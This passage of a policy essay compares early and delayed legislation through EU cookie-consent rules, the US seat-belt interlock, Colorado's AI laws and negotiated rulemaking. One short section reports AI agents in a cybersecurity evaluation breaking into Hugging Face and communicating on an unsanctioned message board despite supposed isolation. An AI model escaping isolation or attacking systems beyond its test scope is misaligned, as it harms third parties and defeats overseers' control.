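That threshold rises if the worst harm comes early. Over the first two years, the early law gives 1.8 expected years of protection and the later law gives none. If those years count double, the early law's total rises to 6.3, and waiting is better only if the later law has more than a 93% chance of passing. If they count triple, the total is 8.1, and waiting is worse even if the later law is certain to pass.

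Romano's concern about quality is a reason to wait. If what legislators learn makes each year of the later law 50% more useful, the threshold falls from 66% to 44%.

Waiting two years is worthwhile only if it makes the law safer or better, for example by winning a second party's support or producing evidence about which duties work. If both laws faced the same 5% risk, the early one would be in force for an expected 8.0 years and the later one for 6.7. The example leaves out weakening, which was more common than repeal for the provisions in Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank.

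### AI in late 2026

AI's capabilities can change enormously in two years. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The tests had no active defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. Still, no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until that April.

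Some of the harm has already occurred outside simulations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. If Coffee is right, an event like this gives legislators a short period in which they can overcome organised opposition, and if they don't act then, they may wait a long time for another.

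*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives a reason to count the early years more heavily. When an AI system is connected to critical infrastructure, a failure can spread into other systems, so the harm from delay multiplies while the burden of early safeguards only adds up. Delay can then be "orders of magnitude costlier". This argument covers certain cases and is not an estimate for AI as a whole, but where it holds, it corresponds to the double or triple weights in the example. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely, which is Collingridge's problem. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* also favours acting early, with rules that adapt as evidence comes in.

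But a law written now may target a technique that developers soon abandon. The EU had this problem with general-purpose models, which negotiators had to fit into the AI Act late. The Act's computation threshold for the most capable of these models could also become outdated, because dangerous models will fall below it if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) criticises the Act's categories for presuming that officials can define and contain risk in advance.

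The legal scholar Matthijs Maas is similarly sceptical of bans on AI techniques, according to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of his work. Such techniques often have both harmless and harmful uses, or don't match any particular harm. The review adds that AI mostly transforms activities that existing jurisdictions cover, and that early attempts to regulate cyberspace sometimes overreached. Where existing law covers a harm, waiting two more years for an AI law does less damage.

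Much of the case for waiting is about what a law should target. Maas proposes focusing on capabilities instead of techniques, which a legislature could do today. A duty to contain agents during tests, or to report a break-in, would still make sense after developers changed how they build models, and would be fairly easy to correct if it worked badly. Waiting makes more sense for a rule that names a training method or a fixed amount of computation.

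Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a later law will pass. As of 4 December 2026, the newsletter Transformer had counted three major frontier AI proposals in the US Congress and no enacted law, so 66% would be a confident estimate there. Legislators who delay a duty to contain or report should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn in the meantime and why they think there will still be enough votes to pass it.

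## Cookie consent and the choice of who must act

Once legislators decide to act, they must choose who does the work of complying. Under the EU's cookie rule, much of that work falls on ordinary people. The rule dates from 2002 and took its present form in 2009, so it has outlasted many technology laws. It has also largely failed, because companies still track people across the web and few of those people have made a real choice about it.

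A cookie is a short piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and can read on later visits. Online shops use cookies to remember what is in a basket. Cookies also allow tracking across websites because most web pages contain parts from several companies. If the same advertising company supplies part of a news page and part of a shoe shop's page, it can use a cookie to recognise the same reader on both. Advertising companies also match their identifiers for the same reader so that they can pool their data.

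### From a right to refuse to a duty to ask

The Commission's 2000 draft of the ePrivacy Directive had no provision on cookies. Parliament added one that required "prior, explicit consent". Tomíšek's *Cookies and EU Law* reports that advertisers and other businesses objected strongly, and that the Council, apparently in response, replaced consent with a duty to inform people and let them refuse. That version became law in 2002.

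Consent returned because of a scandal over Sony BMG music CDs, some of which secretly installed copy-protection software that left computers open to attack. The directive did not apply because it covered only communications services. In 2007 the Commission proposed closing that gap while keeping the right to refuse. Parliament added a consent requirement in September 2008, along with a clause that counted browser settings as prior consent. The Commission rejected this. In May 2009 Parliament voted for consent again, without the browser clause, and the Commission and Council accepted it without giving specific reasons.

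The process took two years, so it was not rushed, but the Commission's 2007 impact assessment did not cover the consent requirement, because Parliament added it later. Governments also disagreed about what they were adopting. Just before the final vote, 13 member states declared that they did not see the new wording as a change, and that people could still "consent" by not refusing. They relied on the directive's preamble, which mentioned a right to refuse and said that people could express consent through browser settings where this was technically possible and effective.

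A preamble guides how a law is read but imposes no duties. A browser clause in the binding text would have let people accept or refuse cookies once for all sites. It could also have made the rule meaningless, since browsers generally accepted cookies by default. Parliament could have required browsers to ask users for their choice and required websites to obey it. Instead, each website had to obtain consent itself.

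Because this was a directive, each country wrote its own version. For a time, the UK regulator treated continued browsing as consent, and Germany kept an opt-out rule in its statute until 2021. In 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, brought a stricter definition of consent and much larger fines. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Planet49 case that a pre-ticked box is not consent under either the old definition or the new one.

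Websites' duties had therefore changed little in 2018. Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, think so many sites installed banners around then because they feared fines. National regulators still disagree about details. Closing a banner counts as a refusal in France but not in Sweden, and the Danish regulator treats a green "accept" button as an improper nudge.

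The law does not require banners, and a site that stores only what it needs to provide its service can do without one. Banners exist because most site operators want to store more than that.

### Why people click yes

The rule requires websites to ask for consent, even though they earn more from advertising when visitors agree to tracking. Each website also designs the question, so it can make agreeing take one click and refusing take three. Visitors come to read an article or buy shoes, and refusing on any single site benefits them too little to justify searching through menus. The next site then asks again. Sites usually record a refusal in a cookie, so people who delete their cookies to protect their privacy see the most banners.

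*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), an earlier study by Nouwens and four co-authors, measured how the design of consent pop-ups affects whether people consent. The researchers showed different pop-ups to a small sample of 40 people as they browsed. Removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while putting detailed choices on that screen lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

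Suppose, for illustration, that a website has a million visitors a month and earns one extra cent from each who agrees to tracking. If hiding the reject button brings in 220,000 more agreements, that one design change earns the site €2,200 a month. Each visitor who would have refused loses only a few seconds, too little to complain about. A competitor that offers a fair choice gives up the €2,200, so honest sites are at a disadvantage unless regulators catch the others.

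### What researchers found on websites

Trevisan and colleagues, in *4 Years of EU Cookie Law* (2019), built a tool that visited more than 35,000 websites and checked which cookies they stored before anyone had clicked anything. On 49% of the sites, tracking companies had already stored profiling cookies, so a visitor's answer to even a fair-looking banner came too late to prevent tracking.

In their 2020 study, Nouwens and co-authors also examined the banners themselves. Among the 10,000 most popular UK websites, they found 680 that used one of the five most common brands of consent software. They set three minimal requirements: visitors had to agree through a deliberate act, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three.

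The 2025 study was much larger, covering 254,148 sites across 31 countries. Nouwens and colleagues found that 67% of them used a consent interface, but only 15% were minimally compliant, mostly because there was no option to reject. The two samples differ too much for the rise from 11.8% to 15% to show that compliance improved. The researchers also found little evidence that regulators' guidance and fines had affected compliance.

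The supplier of the software mattered more. Outside suppliers provide 67% of the banners, and a site's supplier accounts for 18% of the variance in compliance across sites. This doesn't prove that the software causes the differences, because careful websites may choose careful suppliers. But three organisations hold 37% of the market. If that share refers to banners from outside suppliers, those three provide about 42,000 of the banners in the sample. In that case, a regulator who persuaded them to change their standard designs could reach more sites than through years of individual cases.

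### Two attempts to use the browser

The few companies that make browsers could also act for everyone. More than 15 years ago, several browsers offered a setting called Do Not Track, which signaled to websites that the user did not want to be tracked. Websites did not have to respect it, and the advertising industry ignored it.

In January 2017 the Commission proposed an ePrivacy Regulation to replace the directive, with an Article 10 on browser settings. Parliament had its position ready that October, but the Council took until February 2021, and the two never agreed on a text. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the 2009 rule stayed in force. Media associations quoted in Advanced Television's *Media raises concerns on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) count industry criticism of Article 10 among the causes of the withdrawal.

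Germany meanwhile tried a voluntary scheme. It created a legal framework for services that manage people's consent choices, but a late ministerial regulation let websites ignore those choices. The German data protection commissioner has so far certified one such service.

In November 2025 the Commission tried again, in the same package as its proposed amendments to the AI Act. A new Article 88b of the GDPR would have required websites to respect automatic signals from a browser, an operating system or a separate program. Article 88a would have moved the consent rule into the GDPR, let users refuse with one click, and stopped a site from asking again for six months. The Council has since rejected much of this.

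| | Law in force | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rule sits | ePrivacy Directive | GDPR | ePrivacy Directive |
| Binding browser signal | No | Yes, except for news media | No |
| Wait before asking again after a refusal | None in EU law | Six months | Four months |
| Uses that need no consent | Transmitting a communication; providing a service the user asked for | A longer list, including simple audience statistics | Six purposes, including audience measurement and device security |

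The Council's list also includes measuring adverts matched only to the page someone is reading, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Some banners would disappear under this position, but websites would still control the rest, and countries could go on applying the directive in different ways.

### The dispute over the signal

Industry groups campaigned hard against Articles 88a and 88b in the spring of 2026. On 2 June, 46 companies published an open letter about them (IAB Europe, *Industry Coalition Calls for the Digital Omnibus to truly Deliver Simplification*, 2026). On 18 June, the Council's compromise text dropped Article 88b.

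Publishers feared losing the chance to ask their own readers for consent, according to the trade publication Digiday. They also objected to depending on consent at all. The European Publishers Council argued that banners had "distorted the advertising market" and raised costs without winning users' trust, and that Article 88a still left publishers with consent as their main legal basis for using data. Publishers also wanted Article 88b deleted, but their case against it is weaker because news media were exempt from the signal. *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, criticised that exemption as a loophole that would distort the advertising market in the media's favour.

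In a paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, Google described a browser setting that would bind every website at once and warned of a "potentially catastrophic effect on the user experience". But *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that the Commission's text did not provide for a blanket refusal and would have let people manage each site separately. Google also called the idea a "proven-failed architecture", as quoted in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (Heer, 2026). Do Not Track did fail, but the reason was that websites were free to ignore it, which Article 88b would have changed.

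Alliance Digitale (2026), a French digital marketing association, argued more convincingly in an open letter that if browsers manage people's choices, the companies that own the browsers gain power over everyone else who depends on advertising. Google owns both the most widely used browser and a large advertising business, so the worry is reasonable even though Google also opposed the article. The Commission's draft partly addressed this worry by accepting signals from independent programs. Legislators could go further and regulate how browsers present the choice.

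Polish business chambers argued that a general setting may work well for refusing cookies but can hardly provide valid consent, because the GDPR requires consent to be specific and informed, according to Lewiatan (2026), the employers' confederation that published their position. Some existing tools can also communicate consent. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, describes Advanced Data Protection Control, which lets people agree to a particular use by a particular company. Even a signal that could only communicate refusal would help people who always refuse, provided that websites couldn't respond with a banner asking them to reconsider.

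The largest number in the debate comes from Implement Consulting Group's *Gone in one click* (2026), which estimated that browser-level consent would cut advertisers' revenue in the EU by €40–50 billion, or 29–36%. That is revenue for the companies that advertise, not for publishers, and some of the lost sales would presumably go to other businesses. The estimate also assumes that far fewer people would agree to tracking if refusing took one click. If so, many people now agree only because refusing takes effort, as campaigners against the banners have argued. According to the campaign website *Kill the Cookie Banner!*, up to 90% of people click yes and around 3% want tracking.

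Germany and France led the opposition among governments and warned of harm to the European economy. A campaign petition, also called *Kill the Cookie Banner!*, lists Austria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia and Latvia alongside them as supporters of deletion. Germany and the industry groups also wanted an impact assessment first. That was a fair demand, because the Commission had proposed the whole package without a full one. A full assessment might not have changed any government's mind, but it would have removed opponents' most reasonable objection.

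On 10 September, 19 groups asked the EU institutions to restore the signal, though they oppose most of the rest of the package. They included the European consumer federation BEUC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Austrian privacy group noyb. noyb's *Open Letter* argues that binding signals would save people hundreds of millions of hours a year, and that California and other US states already require companies to respect them. US use shows that the technology works, but European law covers more. It requires consent for storing anything non-essential on a device, while the signal commonly used in the US mainly opts people out of having their data sold or shared. Rijo cites a May 2026 study that found this signal could reduce European banners but not eliminate them unless legislators clarified the law.

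Check My Ads, an advertising watchdog that signed the letter, favours combining binding signals with a few narrow exemptions. The UK's data protection regulator has looked at using exemptions alone, for seven advertising purposes such as billing and fraud prevention. These exemptions mean that people aren't asked about low-risk uses. But each one also removes their right to refuse, so a long list would get rid of the banners by removing the protection that consent provides.

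The Council agreed its position on 21 October, two weeks after a first attempt failed. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany thought sites should have to wait only three months before asking for consent again, and wanted exceptions to that rule.

Parliament could still bring the signal back. It plans to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. The February date looks optimistic. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's two lead negotiators were still working through more than 1,500 amendments in early October. They also disagree about the whole package. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla of the centre-right EPP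 wants "a real deregulation agenda".

### The seat-belt interlock

In the early 1970s, when most American drivers left their seat belts unfastened, US regulators tried a much stricter way of changing people's habits. The Department of Transportation planned to require automatic protection, such as airbags, in new cars from August 1975. For cars built in the two years before that, manufacturers could instead fit an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until everyone in the front seats had buckled up. Nearly all chose the interlock for their 1974 models.

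The interlock worked fairly well. Leon Robertson's *Safety Belt Use in Automobiles with Starter-Interlock and Buzzer-Light Reminder Systems* (1975) reported that about 59% of drivers in interlock cars wore belts, against 28% in 1973 models that had only a buzzer and a light. The other 41% got around the device, for example by having it disconnected or keeping the belt buckled behind them.

Drivers hated the seat-belt interlock. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop a car from starting. In October 1974, about 14 months after the first of these cars went on sale, Congress banned regulators from requiring the interlock and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds. A light and a short buzz replaced the interlock, and by the early 1980s only about 11% of drivers wore belts.

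Two later measures did much more. Starting with New York in 1984, states made it an offence to drive without a seat belt. By the late 1990s, federal law required airbags in every new car. About nine in ten Americans in front seats now wear belts. Congress lifted the limit on buzzers in 2012, but regulators still cannot require an interlock.

The seat-belt interlock and the cookie banner both interrupt people who are trying to do something else. A driver could end the interruption only by buckling up or tampering with the car, but a web visitor can end it by clicking "accept". So the interlock changed behaviour and provoked a backlash strong enough to end the requirement, while the cookie rule annoys people without changing much. The companies' incentives also differed, because carmakers earned nothing when drivers left their belts off, while websites earn money when visitors accept cookies.

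### Users, firms or a few intermediaries

A rule that depends on users can still work, as state seat-belt laws have. Fastening a belt takes two seconds, quickly becomes a habit and protects the person who does it, and police can see whether it has been done. Refusing tracking takes longer, never becomes a habit because each site asks differently, and brings a benefit that nobody can see. When a user gives up and accepts, a regulator also cannot tell whether the consent was genuine.

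Placing the duty on each firm works better if regulators can check many firms cheaply. They could not do this with cookie consent because there are too many websites, and each one gains by asking for consent slightly less fairly than its competitors. A ban on certain uses of data would be simpler to check than whether a consent request is fair, though it would also stop people who don't mind tracking from agreeing to it.

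Browser makers and consent-software suppliers are few enough for a regulator to watch. An intermediary can also spare users repeated effort, but only if the rule requires it. The interlock rule applied to only a few carmakers, yet it still made drivers act on every trip. An airbag needs no action from the driver, and a browser signal would need only occasional action from the user.

The political drawback is that a duty on intermediaries threatens a few large companies that can afford to fight it, while a duty on web users meets little organised resistance because each user loses only a few seconds at a time. That seems to best explain why both attempts to repair the cookie rule failed, since haste cannot account for the failure of a regulation that spent eight years in negotiation. Delay probably also made the repair harder. Parliament was already discussing browser settings in 2009, when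 far fewer businesses relied on the banner for income than did by 2026.

The 2009 rule has been in force for 17 years, longer than most laws that legislators regret rushing. But a durable rule must also keep serving its purpose, and this one no longer does, if it ever did. Its failure has also hurt other laws. Nouwens and colleagues note that the public associates the GDPR so closely with cookie banners that people forget its much broader aims.

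Legislators writing AI rules face the same choice of who must act. Under Colorado's 2026 law, for example, a rejected job applicant has to ask for an explanation or a human review. Many employers buy their screening software from outside suppliers, as websites do with their consent banners. Requiring those suppliers to build both the explanation and the review into their software would protect applicants who never think to ask.

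## Colorado's AI law and when to consult

Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, required companies to look for discrimination in their systems before anyone complained. Two years of argument led to SB 26-189, which relies much more on rejected applicants to ask questions. The same senator sponsored both laws and the same governor signed them. Businesses had a say both times, but in 2024 they were arguing about a bill that might never pass, and by 2026 they were bargaining over a law that was about to apply.

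### The 2024 vote

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, worked with a Connecticut senator on identical bills that other states could copy, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). Connecticut's governor threatened to veto the Connecticut bill shortly before Colorado's final votes. Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted Rodriguez to set up a task force instead of passing a law. Rodriguez went ahead with his bill, pointing out that the attorney general could take more advice while writing the detailed rules.

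The bill's wording settled late. Two weeks after the bill was introduced, the first committee to consider it adopted an amendment that replaced its entire text (Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024)). Such an amendment can change a little or a lot, but anyone who had studied the original had to read the whole bill again. Eight more amendments followed in the 14 days before the final vote.

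Business groups complained that the bill moved too fast. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Polis for a veto on 7 May, the day before the final vote, because legislators had "rushed" the bill without properly assessing its effects. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, also called the process "rushed" in a letter obtained by The Colorado Sun (2024). But the sponsors had listened to at least some of the industry. Ruthie Barko of the trade group TechNet told The Sum & Substance that industry leaders had worked with the sponsors throughout and won some improvements, though most of their concerns remained. AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), a joint letter from business organisations, likewise complains that "the overwhelming majority" of their concerns remained. More time might have won these groups more changes, but they still would not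 have wanted the law.

The bill also had few committed supporters. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, testified against it in a House committee (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). The attorney general's office feared that it had too few safeguards. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought it was as good as could be hoped for, but criticised its weak enforcement and its exemption for small businesses. Patashnik's theory of durable reforms would predict trouble for a law with so little organised support.

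### A promise to revise

Polis signed the bill on 17 May 2024 but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect (Pluribus News, *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*). Less than four weeks later, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser published a joint letter promising to revise the law (State of Colorado (2024)). They wanted to narrow the definition of AI and to focus on developers, the companies that build the systems, rather than on smaller companies that only use them. They also proposed replacing advance disclosures with investigations after the fact, and said they were open to a delay.

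The letter probably made the law harder to save. Companies deciding whether to pay for compliance now knew that the governor, the sponsor and the only official who could enforce the law all expected it to change. Waiting was the sensible choice, so they were unlikely to make the investments that tend to protect a reform.

Legislators were slow to agree on the promised changes. They failed to amend the law in their regular 2025 session. Two competing bills then stalled over liability in the August special session, according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026), so legislators agreed only on the delay to June 2026.

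In October 2025 Polis convened a new working group. Klamann, in *Gov. Jared Polis signs new law rewriting Colorado AI regulations targeting discrimination*, describes it as a task force that included technology companies, business groups, and progressive and labour organisations. It met behind closed doors, where business often opposed civil rights and labour groups over liability, appeals and definitions. On 17 March 2026, Polis announced that the group had agreed unanimously. Under its proposal, developers and deployers (the companies, schools and public bodies that use the systems) would share liability according to each one's part in what went wrong, as The Colorado Sun (2026) reported.

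### The lawsuit and the agreed pause

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Weiser in federal court. The company made six constitutional claims, including that the law violated free speech by pushing developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The law's definition of discrimination exempted uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and xAI argued that this exemption wrote discrimination into the law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* summarises the complaint and reproduces the docket.

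The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It argued that to even out their systems' results, companies would have to consider characteristics such as race. President Trump had already singled out Colorado's law in a December 2025 executive order against state AI regulation.

On the day the Justice Department joined, the two sides asked the court to pause the case and enforcement of the law. A magistrate judge granted their joint motion on 27 April. The judge accepted terms that Weiser had agreed to, for practical reasons such as saving the parties the cost of litigation, and did not rule on whether the law was constitutional. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) is therefore easy to misread when its heading says that the court "blocks" enforcement.

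The order protects companies from enforcement over anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on a request from xAI for a preliminary injunction, which would suspend the law while the case continues. xAI must make that request within 28 days after Weiser adopts final rules under the law. Because the order also covers replacement laws, it applied immediately to SB 26-189.

Rodriguez and Senate President James Coleman introduced that bill four days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit cannot have started the revision, since the working group had announced its agreement 23 days before xAI sued, but it may have made legislators keener to finish. The new law left out the exemption that the Justice Department had challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). The exemption was no longer needed because the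 general duty to prevent discrimination was also gone.

### The two laws compared

*Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) and McDermott both compare the new duties with the old ones. These are the main differences.

| Duty | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care | Removed |
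| Risk management programme | Deployers must have one | Removed |
| Impact assessment | Deployers must carry one out every year | Removed |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | Removed |
| Developers' documents for deployers | Must cover testing methods and discrimination risks | Kept in a shorter form |
| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
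| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, data sources and how far the system contributed | Plain-language description within 30 days, with more on request |
| Correcting wrong data | Required | Kept, but scores and opinions are excluded |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable, by a trained person with power to change the decision |

Discrimination remains illegal under older laws. The 2026 law divides liability for it according to fault and voids contracts that make one company pay for another's discrimination. But a rejected applicant who suspects bias now has less information to work with. The 2024 law would have required the employer to examine its system for bias every year, even if no one complained. The 2026 law instead gives the applicant an explanation of a single decision, which rarely reveals a pattern.

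The new law is broader than the 2024 law in two ways. It can cover simple software that only checks whether an answer falls within a set range, which Marmor and colleagues think the 2024 definition of AI would have left out. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), it also applies to organisations of any size, so the small-business exemption that Scherer disliked is gone. But it largely exempts healthcare providers, except when they act as employers.

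The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a breach, unless the breach was knowing or repeated or cannot be fixed. This requirement ends on 1 January 2030. A company can easily add a missing notice within 60 days, but that does less for an applicant who never got the notice, because the employer may have filled the job by then.

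### Did consultation save the law or hollow it out?

Klamann reports that members of the task force pleaded with legislators not to change the key points of their agreement, and that legislators mostly left it alone. The bill then passed with overwhelming support from both parties, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lists the Republican Senate leader among its sponsors. Rodriguez called it a bill that "nobody's happy with, but everyone can live with". On this view, consultation produced a law that could pass and that companies might follow.

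EPIC, a privacy group, saw the result as a loss. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the safety and testing duties that legislators removed, and EPIC says many of the industries most likely to use these systems are exempt. EPIC also notes that Polis, who convened the task force, had publicly supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. The 2024 law's defenders were therefore negotiating in a group set up by a governor who wanted less state regulation, while the Trump administration threatened to challenge the law in court.

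The June 2024 letter helps to test these readings because it records what Colorado's leaders wanted before the task force existed. If pressure alone had shaped the 2026 law, it should have weakened the rules at least as much as the letter proposed. It did so in one respect, by removing the duties to assess risks and report them to the state in advance. But the leaders also proposed that people take their appeals to the attorney general, and the 2026 law still makes the company review its own decision. They wanted to spare smaller companies that use other people's software, but the law requires those companies to send notices and explanations. Consumer and labour groups, or someone arguing on their side, seem to have kept duties that the state's leaders had been ready to give up.

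Late drafting does not explain the pattern of cuts either. Legislators kept the right to appeal against adverse decisions, a late addition that the Colorado Technology Association had complained about in its 2024 letter. They removed the duty to prevent discrimination, which was the central purpose of the bill that Rodriguez had prepared with Connecticut. If they had only been repairing hasty work, they would more likely have done the reverse. Power also did not change hands in Colorado, although it did in Washington.

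Organised opposition, backed from 2025 by the federal government, best explains why the law lost its central duty. Consultation seems to explain why a fair amount of the law survived. The value of the remaining rights will depend on rules the attorney general is still writing.

### The October 2026 hearing

Under SB 26-189, a company has duties only if a system "materially influences" a decision. The system's output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome, and the law lets the attorney general define the phrase further. The attorney general's department published draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a public hearing on 26 October.

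Suppose a recruiter sees a low score from a screening program and rejects the applicant. The draft rules would presume that the score materially influenced the decision, because it concerned the applicant, the recruiter saw it, and the outcome was consistent with it. The employer could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter may reach the same conclusion without the score. That is true, but without some presumption, an employer could always claim that the recruiter would have decided the same way, and the applicant could hardly prove otherwise.

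At the hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries objected that companies would have too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wants the duties to begin at least 12 months after the final rules appear. Otherwise, it would accept a grace period, or staged dates that start with human review. Weiser has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The Chamber is right that such a promise gives companies little basis for planning, because it does not bind later decisions and Weiser's term ends in January 2027, days after the law takes effect.

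Consumer groups argued for the opposite. A lawyer for EPIC told the same hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm. On 20 November, the start date was still 1 January.

The April court order may give companies more time anyway. If Weiser adopted the rules on 15 December, xAI would have until 12 January to ask for an injunction. If the court then ruled on 1 March, companies would be safe from enforcement for anything they did up to 15 March, even if xAI lost. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) interprets the protection the same way. Legislators did not vote for this grace period, and nobody can predict when it would end.

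The docket, last updated on 16 November, showed no request for an injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine had expected one by 11 June, but under the order the 28 days run from the final rules, not from the new law. Lawyers and reporters disagree about how much of the case remains. Klamann thought the rewrite appeared to make it moot, while McDermott expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too. The rewrite removed the provision on diversity that the complaint challenged. An argument that the state cannot force companies to make disclosures could survive, because the law now consists mostly of requirements to give notices and explanations.

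### Evidence from negotiated rulemaking

US federal agencies have used a more formal version of Colorado's task force since the 1980s. An agency usually writes a draft rule, publishes it for comment and then issues a final version. In a negotiated rulemaking, the agency first convenes a committee of the groups the rule will affect, and they try to agree on the draft. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 generally limits the committee to 25 members and defines consensus as unanimity unless the members choose another definition. The agency still publishes the result for comment. Supporters expected negotiation to save time and prevent lawsuits, because the people most likely to sue would have helped write the rule.

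Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, tested both claims in *Assessing Consensus* (1997). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had negotiated more rules than most agencies. Its negotiated rules took an average of 2.8 years, against about three years for its ordinary rules. Opponents went to court over six of its 12 completed negotiated rules (50%), compared with 26% of the EPA's rules in general and 35% of its significant ones.

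Philip Harter, a lawyer who had helped develop negotiated rulemaking, replied in *Assessing the Assessors* (2000) that Coglianese had mistimed some negotiations and counted rules on which the committee had never really agreed. Harter calculated that the EPA's negotiated rules took 751 days, about a third less than ordinary ones. He also thought that counting lawsuits was misleading, because groups often sue to protect their position and then settle before a court considers the rule itself.

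With only twelve negotiated rules, Coglianese's figures are weak evidence that negotiation makes lawsuits more likely, but much better evidence that it doesn't greatly reduce them. If negotiation made no difference and each rule had a 35% chance of a lawsuit, six or more of the twelve would still be challenged about 21% of the time. If negotiation halved each rule's chance to 17.5%, that would happen only about 1% of the time. (Both calculations assume that the lawsuits are independent.) Agencies also chose which rules to negotiate, so the two groups of rules may have differed from the start. Harter's objection about what a lawsuit means is harder to answer with numbers, because a case that settles quickly does less damage than one that overturns a rule.

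Coglianese also suggested that agreement might fail to prevent conflict because negotiation gives people new things to fight about, such as who gets a seat, what the agreement means, and whether the final rule departs from it. Colorado has already had a dispute over what its agreement means. The task force agreed unanimously in March, but by October business and consumer groups were pushing for the attorney general's rules to move in opposite directions.

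### Choosing the participants, the moment and the commitments

A committee should include the groups that could later stop a law or help it survive. Colorado's 2024 sponsors talked to business, but both business and unions ended up opposing them. The later task force included both groups, which made it much harder for either to campaign against the result. A state cannot expect to include everyone, though. xAI sued after the task force had announced its agreement, and the Justice Department followed. A single company can start a constitutional case, so unanimity among committee members offers little protection against a lawsuit. A state needs legal advice on the text before the vote to reduce that risk.

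The best moment to negotiate depends on what happens if the talks fail. In 2024, Polis's administration wanted a task force instead of a law. If those talks had failed, Colorado would have had no AI law, which suited most companies. By 2026, failure meant that the 2024 law, SB 24-205, would apply from 30 June. In an invented example, the 2024 law would cost a company $100,000 a year and the lighter law $30,000. Agreeing to the lighter law would cost the company $30,000 a year if the alternative were no law, but save it $70,000 a year if the 2024 law were certain to apply.

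The threat works only if companies believe it. In this example, the company should accept the lighter law only if it thinks the 2024 law has more than a 30% chance of ever applying. If it puts the chance at 20%, its expected cost without a deal is $20,000, and it does better by refusing. Each postponement lowers that estimate. This may be why the 2025 talks failed, since legislators could always move the date again, and did. In 2026, the federal challenge made the 2024 law less likely to survive, which gave civil rights groups more reason to accept a lighter law.

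Passing a law first and negotiating afterwards can therefore give scattered people more bargaining power than an open-ended task force would. But companies put off compliance while the talks continue, and the state must be willing to enforce the law if the talks fail. The joint letter of June 2024 undermined the threat of enforcement before serious talks had begun. Where both sides already want a law, it would be safer to settle the text with the main groups before the first vote.

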